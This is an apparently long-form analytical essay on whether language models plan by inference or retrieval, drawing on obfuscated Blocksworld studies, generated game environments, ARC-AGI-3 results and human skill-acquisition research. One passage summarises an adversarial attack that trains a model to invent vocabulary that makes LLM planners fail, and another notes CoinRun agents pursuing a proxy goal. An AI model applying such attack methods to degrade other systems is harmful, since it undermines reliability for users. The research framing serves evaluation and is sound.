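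Here is one problem with three blocks, written both ways:

| | Ordinary names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c is on a; a and b are on the table; b and c are clear; the hand is empty | c craves a; planet a; planet b; province b; province c; harmony |
| Goal | a is on b | a craves b |
| Plan | Unstack c from a; put down c; pick up a; stack a on b | Feast c from a; succumb c; attack a; overcome a from b |

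A reader can find the second plan without knowing what the words stand for. Only *overcome a from b* makes a crave b, and it requires pain a and province b, the second of which is already true. *Attack a* would add pain a, but it requires province a, which is missing. *Feast c from a* can be done immediately and would add province a. It also deletes harmony, which *attack a* requires, but *succumb c* restores it.

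A symbolic planner works in this way with either vocabulary, because all it does with a name is check whether it matches another name. Let f be the renaming. As long as f gives different things different names, renaming the result of an action is the same as doing the renamed action:

f((S ∪ facts added) − facts deleted) = (f(S) ∪ f(facts added)) − f(facts deleted).

If this holds for every action, it holds for a whole plan. A plan therefore solves the original problem exactly when its renamed version solves the renamed problem.

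A system that retrieves plans by familiar words should do much worse, because plenty of text describes taking things off a pile to reach what is underneath, but almost none describes feasting object c from object a to attack object a.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati proposed this test to find out why language models were improving. In early 2023, GPT-4 could solve about 30 percent of Blocksworld problems, more than its predecessors. In Communications of the ACM, he asked whether GPT-4 had begun to search for plans or had only become better at approximate retrieval. He saw nothing in how language models are trained or used to suggest that they could do principled reasoning, which often requires a computationally hard search. Further training on solved planning problems would not change his mind, because he thought this only turns planning into a memory task.

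He did not mean that a model looks up stored documents. His slides for the machine-learning conference ICML state that language models "do not index and retrieve." They produce a continuation of the prompt that resembles their training text and may or may not be correct.

The first of two 2023 versions of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, from Kambhampati's group, introduced a disguised Blocksworld modeled on a "Mystery" domain by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. The later version tested GPT-4 on 600 problems. The model solved 210 with ordinary names, one with misleading words and none with random names. *PlanBench* (2022), which describes the group's standard set of planning tests, includes the disguised problems under the name Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4's scores in that paper were slightly higher, at 4.3 percent with misleading words and 2 percent with random names.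 Both papers attribute the model's successes with ordinary names to pattern matching, on the grounds that reasoning should still work when the names change.

That was a reasonable conclusion for GPT-4, and another model's errors are even more suggestive. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* tested a language model trained on planning problems with their usual names. None of its plans for the renamed problems was valid, and it tended to ignore the new rules and write actions from the original Blocksworld. A system working from the given rules would have no reason to write "unstack" in a plan for a problem that has no such action.

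*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best score by an ordinary language model at that time was 62.6 percent, achieved by a Llama model on the version with familiar names. It concludes that planning "cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone." But OpenAI's o1 models, which the paper also tested, did far better.

In the fuller tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of Mystery Blocksworld. The Mystery words had been public for some time, so the model might have learned from its training text that "feast" stood for "unstack." Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a new version that used random strings instead. o1-preview solved 37.3 percent of it, while earlier models had solved none. The lower score may mean that the published words had helped, but the prompt format had also changed.

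### New tasks for newer models

These problems were small, with at most five blocks and sixteen steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test in November 2025 and added newer models in a 2026 revision. They took eight domains, each with its own actions and rules, from the 2023 International Planning Competition:

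- Blocksworld
- Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies
- Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor with several robots
- Miconic: take elevator passengers to their floors
- Rovers: collect samples and images with planetary vehicles
- Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares
- Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts with them
- Transport: deliver packages by truck

The test used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks went up to several hundred blocks. Each model received the formal rules, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL then checked each plan step by step, and only plans that passed counted.

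For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, with half an hour and eight gigabytes of memory for each task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The researchers then replaced every name in every domain with a random string and tested the models again. They did not need to rerun the planners, because the new names could not affect them.

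| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 did what retrieval by familiar words predicts. On problems made of meaningless strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 5.7 percent of its successes and came within three tasks of a competition winner. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, 39 against 35. Differences of a few tasks mean little, since each model had a single attempt, but retrieving plans by English words could not account for 231 solved tasks.

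Mystery Blocksworld has become easy for some models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0 percent of it without help, and 97.5 percent of a misleadingly renamed delivery domain. GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3 and 7.3 percent, respectively. Renaming doesn't fully explain these low scores, because GPT-5.4 also solved only 49.3 percent of the delivery problems with ordinary names. The grading may also have contributed, since a smaller language model judged whether each plan corresponded to a reference plan and could have rejected valid plans that took a different route. GPT-5.4 could evidently read the renamed descriptions, because it reached 100 percent on Mystery Blocksworld when it translated the problems into formal rules and a classical planner solved them.

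### Recognizing a problem by its structure

Retrieval is still possible after renaming. Someone who knows Blocksworld well might notice from the table of renamed actions that harmony involves no particular block, that two actions remove it and the other two restore it, and that the actions come in pairs that undo each other. This pattern resembles a hand that is either empty or full. If harmony means an empty hand, pain must mean holding something, and the other terms are easy to match. The person can then recall how to solve Blocksworld and write the answer in the new words.

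In retrieval by structure, the system finds a stored plan or method by its pattern of preconditions and effects instead of by names. Obfuscation does not change that pattern, so it cannot rule out this kind of retrieval.

The store does not need a plan for each arrangement of blocks, because one method works for all of them. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used a well-known method for Blocksworld, unstacking everything onto the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice and each move takes two actions, so n blocks need at most 4n actions. A policy could follow this method without search, because any clear block that is still on another block can come off next. With this method, a plan of a thousand steps for several hundred blocks isn't hard to find, though it is hard to write out without a mistake.

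A learned policy can even be unaffected by renaming. *GADAR* (2026) describes a planner that learns from example plans to rank the available actions. The planner turns each problem into a graph, and an automatic test confirms that a problem and its renamed copy produce the same graph, so its choices cannot depend on the names. Its chance of success is therefore the same before and after renaming, and doing equally well on renamed problems is no evidence that it looks ahead.

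Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning gives some indication of how much it relied on recognizing the domains. With every name replaced, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by inferring that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

The model lost seven tasks in the four domains it did not identify, going from 141 to 134 (losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1), and seven in the four it did identify, going from 104 to 97. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse in the domains it did not identify. The comparison supports Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that recalling a domain cannot fully explain the model's ability.

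But all eight domains come from a public competition, and a model might use what it knows about Rovers without ever naming it. Some of the domains are also repetitive. In Spanner, a rule as simple as "pick up every spanner you pass, then tighten the nuts" could produce much of a plan. A model that does not recognize Spanner still has to find such a rule, however. If it works the rule out from what the renamed actions require and bring about, it has made a means-end inference, even if it then applies the rule mechanically.

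### What Kambhampati says now

Kambhampati would not accept Gemini's written reasoning as evidence. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the text a model produces before its answer need not lead logically to that answer. They point to models trained on the step-by-step workings of search algorithms. Much of what these models wrote before answering was invalid under the algorithm's rules, yet they could still reach correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reported on the paper after the group presented it at ICML 2026.

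If they are right, Gemini's failure to write "Rovers" doesn't show that it failed to recognize Rovers. We also can't safely conclude that recognizing Sokoban helped it solve Sokoban.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the newer models plan better. They attribute this to developers moving part of the checking into training. A model attempts many problems, an outside program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They describe this as partially "compiling the verifier signal into the generator." In their view, the model then makes better guesses, which someone should still check.

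This account is plausible as a history of the models, but the training method does not show what a model learned, just as it did not for the network that learned the two-step task. A model could have learned a collection of methods for familiar kinds of problem, or a general procedure for combining whatever preconditions and effects it is shown, which would be means-end inference. The results on unrecognized domains fit a general procedure better, although they do not rule out a large collection of methods.

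### Why a lower score is weak evidence

Symbolic planners do equally well after renaming but people don't, even though the early papers assumed that any system that reasons would. In 1985 the psychologists Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported that people took up to sixteen times as long to solve some versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as others with the same underlying structure. A reader who followed the three-block plan in both vocabularies probably found the second one slower and lost track of what "province" meant at least once, but was still working out what to do. The human baseline in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* used ordinary blocks, so it doesn't show how much worse people would do on Mystery Blocksworld.

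Meaningless names make it harder to keep track of what is true, and every plan depends on that. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, measured this without asking for any planning. They gave models the formal rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves, and asked for the position at the end. These are the shares of positions that Gemini 2.5 Pro got exactly right:

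| Names in the rules | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% |
| Random strings | 64.3% |
| Numbered terms (term1, term2) | 58.3% |
| Ordinary nouns such as "chair" | 52.3% |

The model did not have to choose any moves, so the drop cannot come from an inability to choose means to an end. All three renamings remove the familiar cues but do different amounts of harm, which suggests that they have other effects too. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that ordinary nouns do the most harm because their real meanings interfere, while numbered terms are easy to confuse with each other.

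Small slips add up over a long plan. Suppose a model works out every plan correctly but has a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step with ordinary names and a 3 percent chance with arbitrary ones. It would complete a sixteen-step plan without error 85 percent of the time with ordinary names (0.99¹⁶) and 61 percent with arbitrary ones (0.97¹⁶). An observer might attribute the difference to lost retrieval, although this hypothetical model retrieves nothing. Debnath and colleagues found that renaming lowered a model's success on forty otherwise unchanged problems. The extra failures were all badly formed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold, and either slips or a poor grasp of the rules could produce both kinds.

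In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the replacement names that would make plans fail most often. They trained a small language model to invent names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed, and used a symbolic solver to confirm that the renamed problems still had solutions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89 percent of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 56 percent with random English words and 33 percent with the invented names. In a task much like the robot's, where an agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door, the invented names reduced its success rate from 83 to 14 percent.

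Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to say what each invented name probably meant. In an easy task about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings, even for names it had failed to plan with, and it planned well once they put its translations into the problem. It also recovered most of the Blocksworld names, with slightly more difficulty. So the model could identify the structure and plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. When a checker reported its errors and it could try up to three times, its success on Blocksworld with the invented names rose from 33 to 76 percent, which would be unlikely if it had no grasp of the problem.

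The translations also make a pass harder to interpret. A model that can turn "feast" back into "unstack" can do so before it plans, without showing this step in its output, and then retrieve whatever it would have retrieved for the ordinary problem.

An experimenter can make retrieval by structure fail by renaming everything and changing one rule so that the recognized method no longer works. In Blocksworld, the table might hold only a few blocks at a time. The problem would still look much like Blocksworld, but a model that recognized it and began unstacking everything would soon run out of room on the table. A model that worked from the stated rules would have to find another way to store the blocks, and the experimenter could use a classical planner to confirm beforehand that one exists.

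## Worlds with unfamiliar rules: generated environments and ARC-AGI-3

A Blocksworld with too small a table is a single new test, and developers can train their models on it as soon as someone publishes it. But a program can generate new problems faster than anyone can collect the answers. Video games have used this technique, called procedural generation, for decades to give players new levels.

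For the robot, such a program might take a building of twenty rooms and nineteen doors, choose at random which doors to lock, and put the robot, the parcel and a key that fits every lock in random rooms. A classical planner then looks for a solution, and the program discards any building that has none. The starting rooms and the locks alone allow 20³ × 2¹⁹ problems, more than four billion.

No robot could store a list of actions for each of these buildings. But with a few more lines for finding its way from room to room, the six-line policy can deliver parcels in them without looking ahead. Success on a huge number of new problems therefore rules out very little unless the problems are new in ways that such a policy can't handle.

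### Three kinds of novelty

A generator can change the layout, the combination of rules, or the rules themselves. A new layout only moves the rooms, doors and objects around.

A new combination brings together rules the robot has met only separately. Suppose that in one building locks turned only in the dark, and in another the robot could find a parcel only in the light. The test building has both rules, and its only light switch is in the hall. A robot that reacts to one rule at a time will turn off the light, unlock the door, go in and fail to find the parcel. A robot that works out the whole sequence will turn the light back on before it goes in.

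Suppose a new rule makes the storeroom door open only while the key is on the floor. Once the robot has found this out, it should take the key off its hook and drop it, even though it learned in every earlier job to put the key in the lock.

| What is new | Retrieval that should fail | Retrieval that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A fixed list or an exact table | A policy learned on many layouts |
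| Combination of known rules | The nearest old plan with names substituted; a policy that learned each rule separately | A policy trained on many such combinations |
| Rule | A policy or cached map learned under the old rules | Recognizing the rule as a known type and reusing a method for it |

Whether a rule is new depends on what the system has encountered before. The rule about the key is new to the robot, but a language model's training data may describe hundreds of video games in which a weight on a floor plate opens a door.

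### Agents in generated worlds

In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of sixteen simple video games with generated levels. They used rewards to train agents on a limited number of levels, then tested them on new ones. With a few hundred training levels, agents usually did much worse on the new levels than on the old ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The agents were evidently learning details of particular levels until there were too many to learn. Only the layouts changed between levels, so a good enough policy could pass the test.

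In CoinRun, one of these games, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they put the coin elsewhere, agents that coped well with new levels often ran past it to the end. Doing well on new levels therefore doesn't show that an agent is choosing its actions to reach the coin.

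Alchemy, which Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, changes what actions do. The player dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, and the effect of each potion depends on a hidden "chemistry" that stays the same for ten rounds and then changes. A good player would work out the chemistry in the early rounds and use it in the later ones. Wang and colleagues' agents scored little better than a simple program that used potions at random.

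DeepMind's XLand, also from 2021, generated three-dimensional worlds and goals for them, such as having one object near another. It built the goals from a small set of relations, so a new task was usually a new combination of familiar parts. After training on a vast number of tasks, agents earned some reward on nearly all the held-out tasks. DeepMind noted that an agent in an unfamiliar situation often moved objects around until it happened to reach a rewarded state. This policy is useful, but it doesn't require the agent to predict what any move will do.

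A 2023 version added hidden rules by which two touching objects turn into something else, and agents learned over several tries about as quickly as people did. But the hidden rules in the test came from the same family as those in training. An agent could have learned in training how to identify the rule and what to do under each one, much as the latent-state program did with the two rockets. A new rule from a familiar family is closer to a new combination than to an unfamiliar kind of rule.

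### Exploring first and planning later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning the rules from using them. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, which include growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim. The player first explores a world without any goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. One of three tests follows:

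- **Planning:** bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- **Change detection:** say when one of the world's rules changed.
- **Prediction:** pick the right content for a hidden part of the last picture from six options.

The planning test rules out cached values, because no action earned a reward during exploration. It doesn't rule out a cached map, which can be used for a new goal as easily as for swapped rewards. To rule that out too, an experimenter would have to change a rule after exploration, tell the player about the change and then ask for a plan. AutumnBench changes rules, but the player only has to identify when the change happened.

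People beat all five language models in every world and on all three tests. Warrier and colleagues set a high human standard by using the 80th-percentile score among twenty attempts at each problem. The models, which included o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025. Newer models do far better at unfamiliar games, but the record of how these five explored is still useful.

Resets and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5 percent of people's distinct actions. For every model, the two together made up no more than 7 percent, and Claude never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also repeated much more of what they had just done than the models did, as someone would if they wanted to change one thing and compare the results. The models often kept using a rule after later observations contradicted it.

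The lack of resets makes the low scores hard to read as failures of planning, since a model can't plan with a rule it never discovered. However, Warrier and colleagues do not claim that the lack of resets caused those scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games in which nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In earlier tests in the series, the test-taker saw a few pairs of colored grids and had to infer the rule that turned one into the other, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to act to discover the rules and the goal.

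Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colors. The player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell, and nothing moves between turns. People designed the games by hand, using only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures of things like door keys, so the player gets even less help from familiar names than in obfuscated Blocksworld. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules introduced earlier.

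The designers had a program play at random, and accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. They also had ten members of the public try each game, and kept it only if at least two finished every level the first time they played.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden, harder and mostly built on different mechanics. To show why scores on the public games prove nothing, the foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on them without any inference, by replaying recorded human moves from an exact table.

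The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If the agent completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, then

level score = (h / a)²,

with a small allowance for beating the baseline. The baseline is a slightly better than average person among those who completed the level, for instance the third-best of five. Levels that the agent doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last makes up a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

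An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores only 25 percent. A score of 60 percent doesn't mean the agent failed 40 percent of the games. Most people would also score below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

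Counting actions makes the result more informative about inference. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could, and completed 18 levels that way. Such a search can find a solution without identifying the goal, but it uses a lot of actions. The foundation also ends a language model's attempt at a level after five times as many actions as a person typically takes, so the model can do little learning by trial and error.

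### From under 1 percent to 100

When the foundation released the test, the best score by a leading language model was 0.5 percent. The table gives later scores on hidden games under two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can use its earlier work.

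| Released in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dated scores up to November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness figures for the last three models, from the results the foundation released on December 4.

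TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

The foundation also ran a Kaggle competition for programs that work offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56 percent, so even systems much smaller than the leading models can now play most of these games reasonably well.

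### What a harness can add

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves also disappeared.

OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and old material summarized instead of cut. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The model was the same in both runs, and the new settings contained no information about the games. Much of its trouble in the first run came from losing earlier reasoning and material, but an observer who had seen only that run might have concluded that it was bad at working out how to reach a goal.

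The Decoder reports the foundation's reply that a standard setup without any one company's special settings keeps the comparison between models fair. That is a good reason to use it for ranking, and deciding what to write down is an ability worth measuring. But the provider adapter gives better evidence about inference, because even a person who plans well would do badly if they forgot every thought after each move.

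Some harnesses add much more than memory. Before the release, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the games well enough to win with the right handmade strategy, but that such strategies don't carry over to unseen games. When a harness contains a strategy, part of the success is due to the people who wrote it, and the system is retrieving their plan.

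The Duke harness might have contained what the model needed to know about a game, so its high score is weak evidence of what the model worked out. A pass with a harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning is stronger evidence, because that harness can't have supplied the answer.

TNW notes that Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the provider adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none." That run should have produced little private reasoning to retain, so retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the harnesses. Much of the difference may come from keeping a better record of the game itself. Astra may also be able to do much of the work without writing it out.

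A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can have several causes, since a player has to explore, learn the rules, guess the goal, remember what it has learned and then plan. Suppose a system plans perfectly but learns the rules in only 60 percent of games, and remembers them for long enough in half of those. It will win 30 percent of the games. An experimenter can test whether planning is the weak point by giving the system the rules and the goal in writing and letting it play again. If it now wins nearly every game, it could already plan. If it still loses even though it understood the rules, planning is more likely to be the problem.

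### Did Astra infer its plans?

The case for inference rests partly on how few actions Astra took. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels. If the hidden games stayed hidden, Astra could not have relied on stored solutions to them, and it took too few actions to build up cached values by trial and error.

Astra also wrote compact logical rules for each game in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a Kaggle program that does something similar more explicitly. It tests ideas about a game in short bursts of action, then records confirmed and rejected rules in files it can consult later. The program was not trained on the test games, so anything it learned about a game had to be in these files or in its context. It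 scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard.

On the retrieval account, such a system has a large stock of game mechanics and finds the ones that fit. There is direct evidence that earlier models tried this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts and found that the two models kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory.

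A win could be just as misleading about whether a model had learned the rules. In a game called ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and the model never recovered.

Astra might do the same as these models, with a larger stock and better judgment about what fits. Hidden games don't rule this out, because although the games themselves "can't be memorized," as ARC Prize says, their mechanics can. Pushing, rotating, mirroring and matching shapes appear in thousands of published games, and a developer could generate any number of games in the style of the public ones and train a model on them.

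The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Their puzzles are easy to check automatically, so a model can repeatedly invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions until it has covered most of the possibilities. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used ARC's standard color for each number although the prompt didn't give the colors, which suggests it had seen a good deal of ARC material in training. Outsiders can't find out how much of Astra's training resembled ARC-AGI-3.

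But recognizing a mechanic differs from retrieving a plan. If the robot recognizes that a floor plate opens the door, it has recalled an action's effect, but it still has to work out that it should drop the key on the plate before it fetches the parcel. Means-end inference needs information about actions, which can come from memory as well as from experiment. A large stock of remembered mechanics would thus explain why Astra needed so little exploration, but would not by itself explain how it arranged its moves in a level it had never seen.

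To explain that too, the retrieval account needs a stock of methods, each for winning with a certain mechanic. Single methods may be enough for the early levels. In the later levels several mechanics interact, and following the method for one can easily spoil the conditions for another. Astra's near-perfect score includes those later levels, which carry the most weight. I would be surprised if stored methods alone could produce that score, though a policy trained on a great many interacting mechanics might. The scores are much weaker evidence that Astra learned the mechanics from scratch.

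The written rules would be stronger evidence if someone showed that the system depends on them. Kambhampati's warning about intermediate text applies here, because a model could write a correct rule and choose its moves in some other way. With a program like Frieder's, an experimenter could edit one rule in the files between levels, for example by swapping the effects of two keys. If the program then makes moves that fit the false rule, at least until play shows the rule is wrong, it is using the rule to choose them. If it keeps playing correctly from the start, it was choosing its moves some other way.

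ARC Prize itself regards the test as limited, since every game has fixed rules without chance and a definite end.

### What a generator would have to guarantee

ARC-AGI-3 tried to measure the novelty of its games by program length. It treated two games as probably too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined.

This is a lenient standard. Suppose each game needs a program of 100 lines, and one program of 120 lines can play both. It is only 40 percent shorter than the 200 lines of two separate programs, so the games count as different. Yet someone who already has a program for the first game needs only about twenty more lines for the second. A stricter measure would be

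novelty = L(new game | store) / L(new game),

where L(new game) is the length of the shortest program that plays the game, and L(new game | store) is the length of what one must add to the methods already stored. In the example this is 20/100, or 0.2. A value near 1 would mean that the stored methods are of almost no help.

Nobody can calculate this for a language model without an inventory of its store, and there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. The measure is also flawed in principle if the store includes a general planning procedure, because that procedure would shorten the program for any new game, yet using it is what the test is meant to detect. The store must therefore include only ready-made methods, and nothing in a network marks which parts those are.

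A generator could still give weaker guarantees that rule out the retrieval explanations people actually propose. To do so, it should create its games after the system's training has ended, from rules that the developers have never seen samples of. Developers can train a system on games from a generator that has been public for a year, however many games it can produce. People who make games by hand can invent rules that no existing program would produce, but they can make only a limited number of games.

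A method learned from earlier games must also fail in the new one. ARC-AGI-3's designers had a random player try each level. An experimenter could run the same check with a much stronger player by training a purely reactive policy on all the earlier games and rejecting the new game if the policy wins. If it loses, the best store of learned responses the experimenter could build is not enough to win the game, though a better one might be.

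Finally, a planner must be able to win, and the player must be able to discover the rules. Otherwise a failure wouldn't be evidence about inference. In the building where the storeroom opens when the key is on the floor, the robot should have a chance to see the key fall and the door open. The experimenter can then hang the key back on its hook, put a parcel in the storeroom for the first time, and watch whether the robot drops the key or tries it in the lock.

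## Time as evidence: people who stop counting and start remembering

Most of the tests so far looked at what a system chose to do, but how long it took to choose is also evidence. Suppose the storeroom key is in a locked drawer, and the drawer's key is in a locked cupboard. A robot that works backward from the parcel has more steps to work through before it can choose its first action, so it should take longer to start moving. A robot that looks up a stored plan only has to find the right entry, so its delay should depend on how familiar the problem is rather than on how many steps the plan has.

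The pause before the first move matters more than the total time. The robot with the six-line policy would also deliver the parcel later if it had more locks to open, but it picks each action as it comes to it, so it would start just as quickly. (With language models, researchers often measure how much text the model writes before its answer.)

### Counting through the alphabet

The best-known experiment on this principle used arithmetic with letters, which people don't learn at school. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes the task, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. At first they count. For E + 5 = K, they go through F, G, H, I and J, notice that J is not K, and answer "false." Each letter they count typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to their response time.

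Each participant practiced with ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Every letter appeared with the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, once in a true equation and once in a false one, for a total of 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 problems. Participants saw each problem six times a session for twelve sessions, or 72 times in all. Every problem came up equally often, so A + 5 could not be slower than A + 2 just because it was less familiar.

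Logan and Klapp published the full results in 1991. Each extra letter added 486 milliseconds to the eight participants' answers in the first session but only 45 in the twelfth. In a thirteenth session, they got the half of the alphabet they had not practiced. They became much slower, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. If they had simply become better at counting through letters, they should have done well on the new ones too.

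### A race between counting and memory

Logan's explanation is that people store a separate memory, or instance, each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes back, they start counting and retrieving every instance of it at the same time, and they answer with whichever finishes first. Counting takes as long as before, but the number of instances grows. The fastest of many retrievals is usually quicker than the fastest of a few, just as the winning time in a race tends to improve when more people enter, even if no runner gets faster.

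In the simplest version, the time to retrieve one instance varies at random around an average of m, and the chance that the retrieval is still unfinished after time t is e^(−t/m). With n independent instances, the chance that none has finished is

(e^(−t/m))ⁿ = e^(−nt/m).

This is the same distribution with an average of m/n, so ten instances give an answer in a tenth of the time. If counting also varies in this way, around an average of k, the average time for the whole race is

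1 / (1/k + n/m).

Suppose counting takes 1,000 milliseconds for two letters and 2,500 for five, and retrieving a single instance takes 5,000. Leaving out the time needed to read the problem and press a key, the race gives these averages:

| Stored instances | Two letters | Five letters | Extra time per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ms | 2,500 ms | 500 ms |
| 5 | 500 ms | 714 ms | 71 ms |
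| 20 | 200 ms | 227 ms | 9 ms |

With only five instances, the slope has fallen by 86 percent, even though counting is no faster than before and still finishes first half the time on the two-letter problem.

Real people improve more slowly than this. Logan shows that with a more flexible distribution of retrieval times, called the Weibull, the average shrinks in proportion to a smaller power of n. Adding a fixed time a that no amount of practice removes gives

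RT = a + bN^(−c),

where RT is the response time, N is the number of times the person has met the problem, b is the most that practice can save and c is the rate of learning. For true equations with the number 2, Logan's fitted values were a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. The formula gives 2,436 milliseconds for the first encounter, 1,445 for the eighth and 913 for the seventy-second. The first seven repetitions therefore save about a second, and the next 64 save about half a second.

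By itself, this power law is weak evidence for retrieval. Skills from cigar rolling to proving geometry theorems speed up in the same way, and theories in which a general procedure gets faster also predict it. Logan's theory also predicts that the spread of response times will shrink with the same exponent as the average, and his data fitted that prediction reasonably well. But he acknowledges that the rival theories made no prediction about the spread, so the result does not count against them.

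The problems with the number 5 did not fit a single curve. After about 24 encounters people suddenly began to improve faster, and several said they had deliberately memorized these problems because these were the hardest. Logan did the same when he tried out the experiment. He remembered A + 5 = F through the psychologist A. F. Sanders, and G + 5 = L through his own initials.

### The case for faster counting

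In *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues estimate that excluding the memorized problems that add 5 raises the slope in Logan and Klapp's last practice session from 45 to about 125 milliseconds per letter. People can recite the alphabet at about that speed, so the participants may still have been counting quickly.

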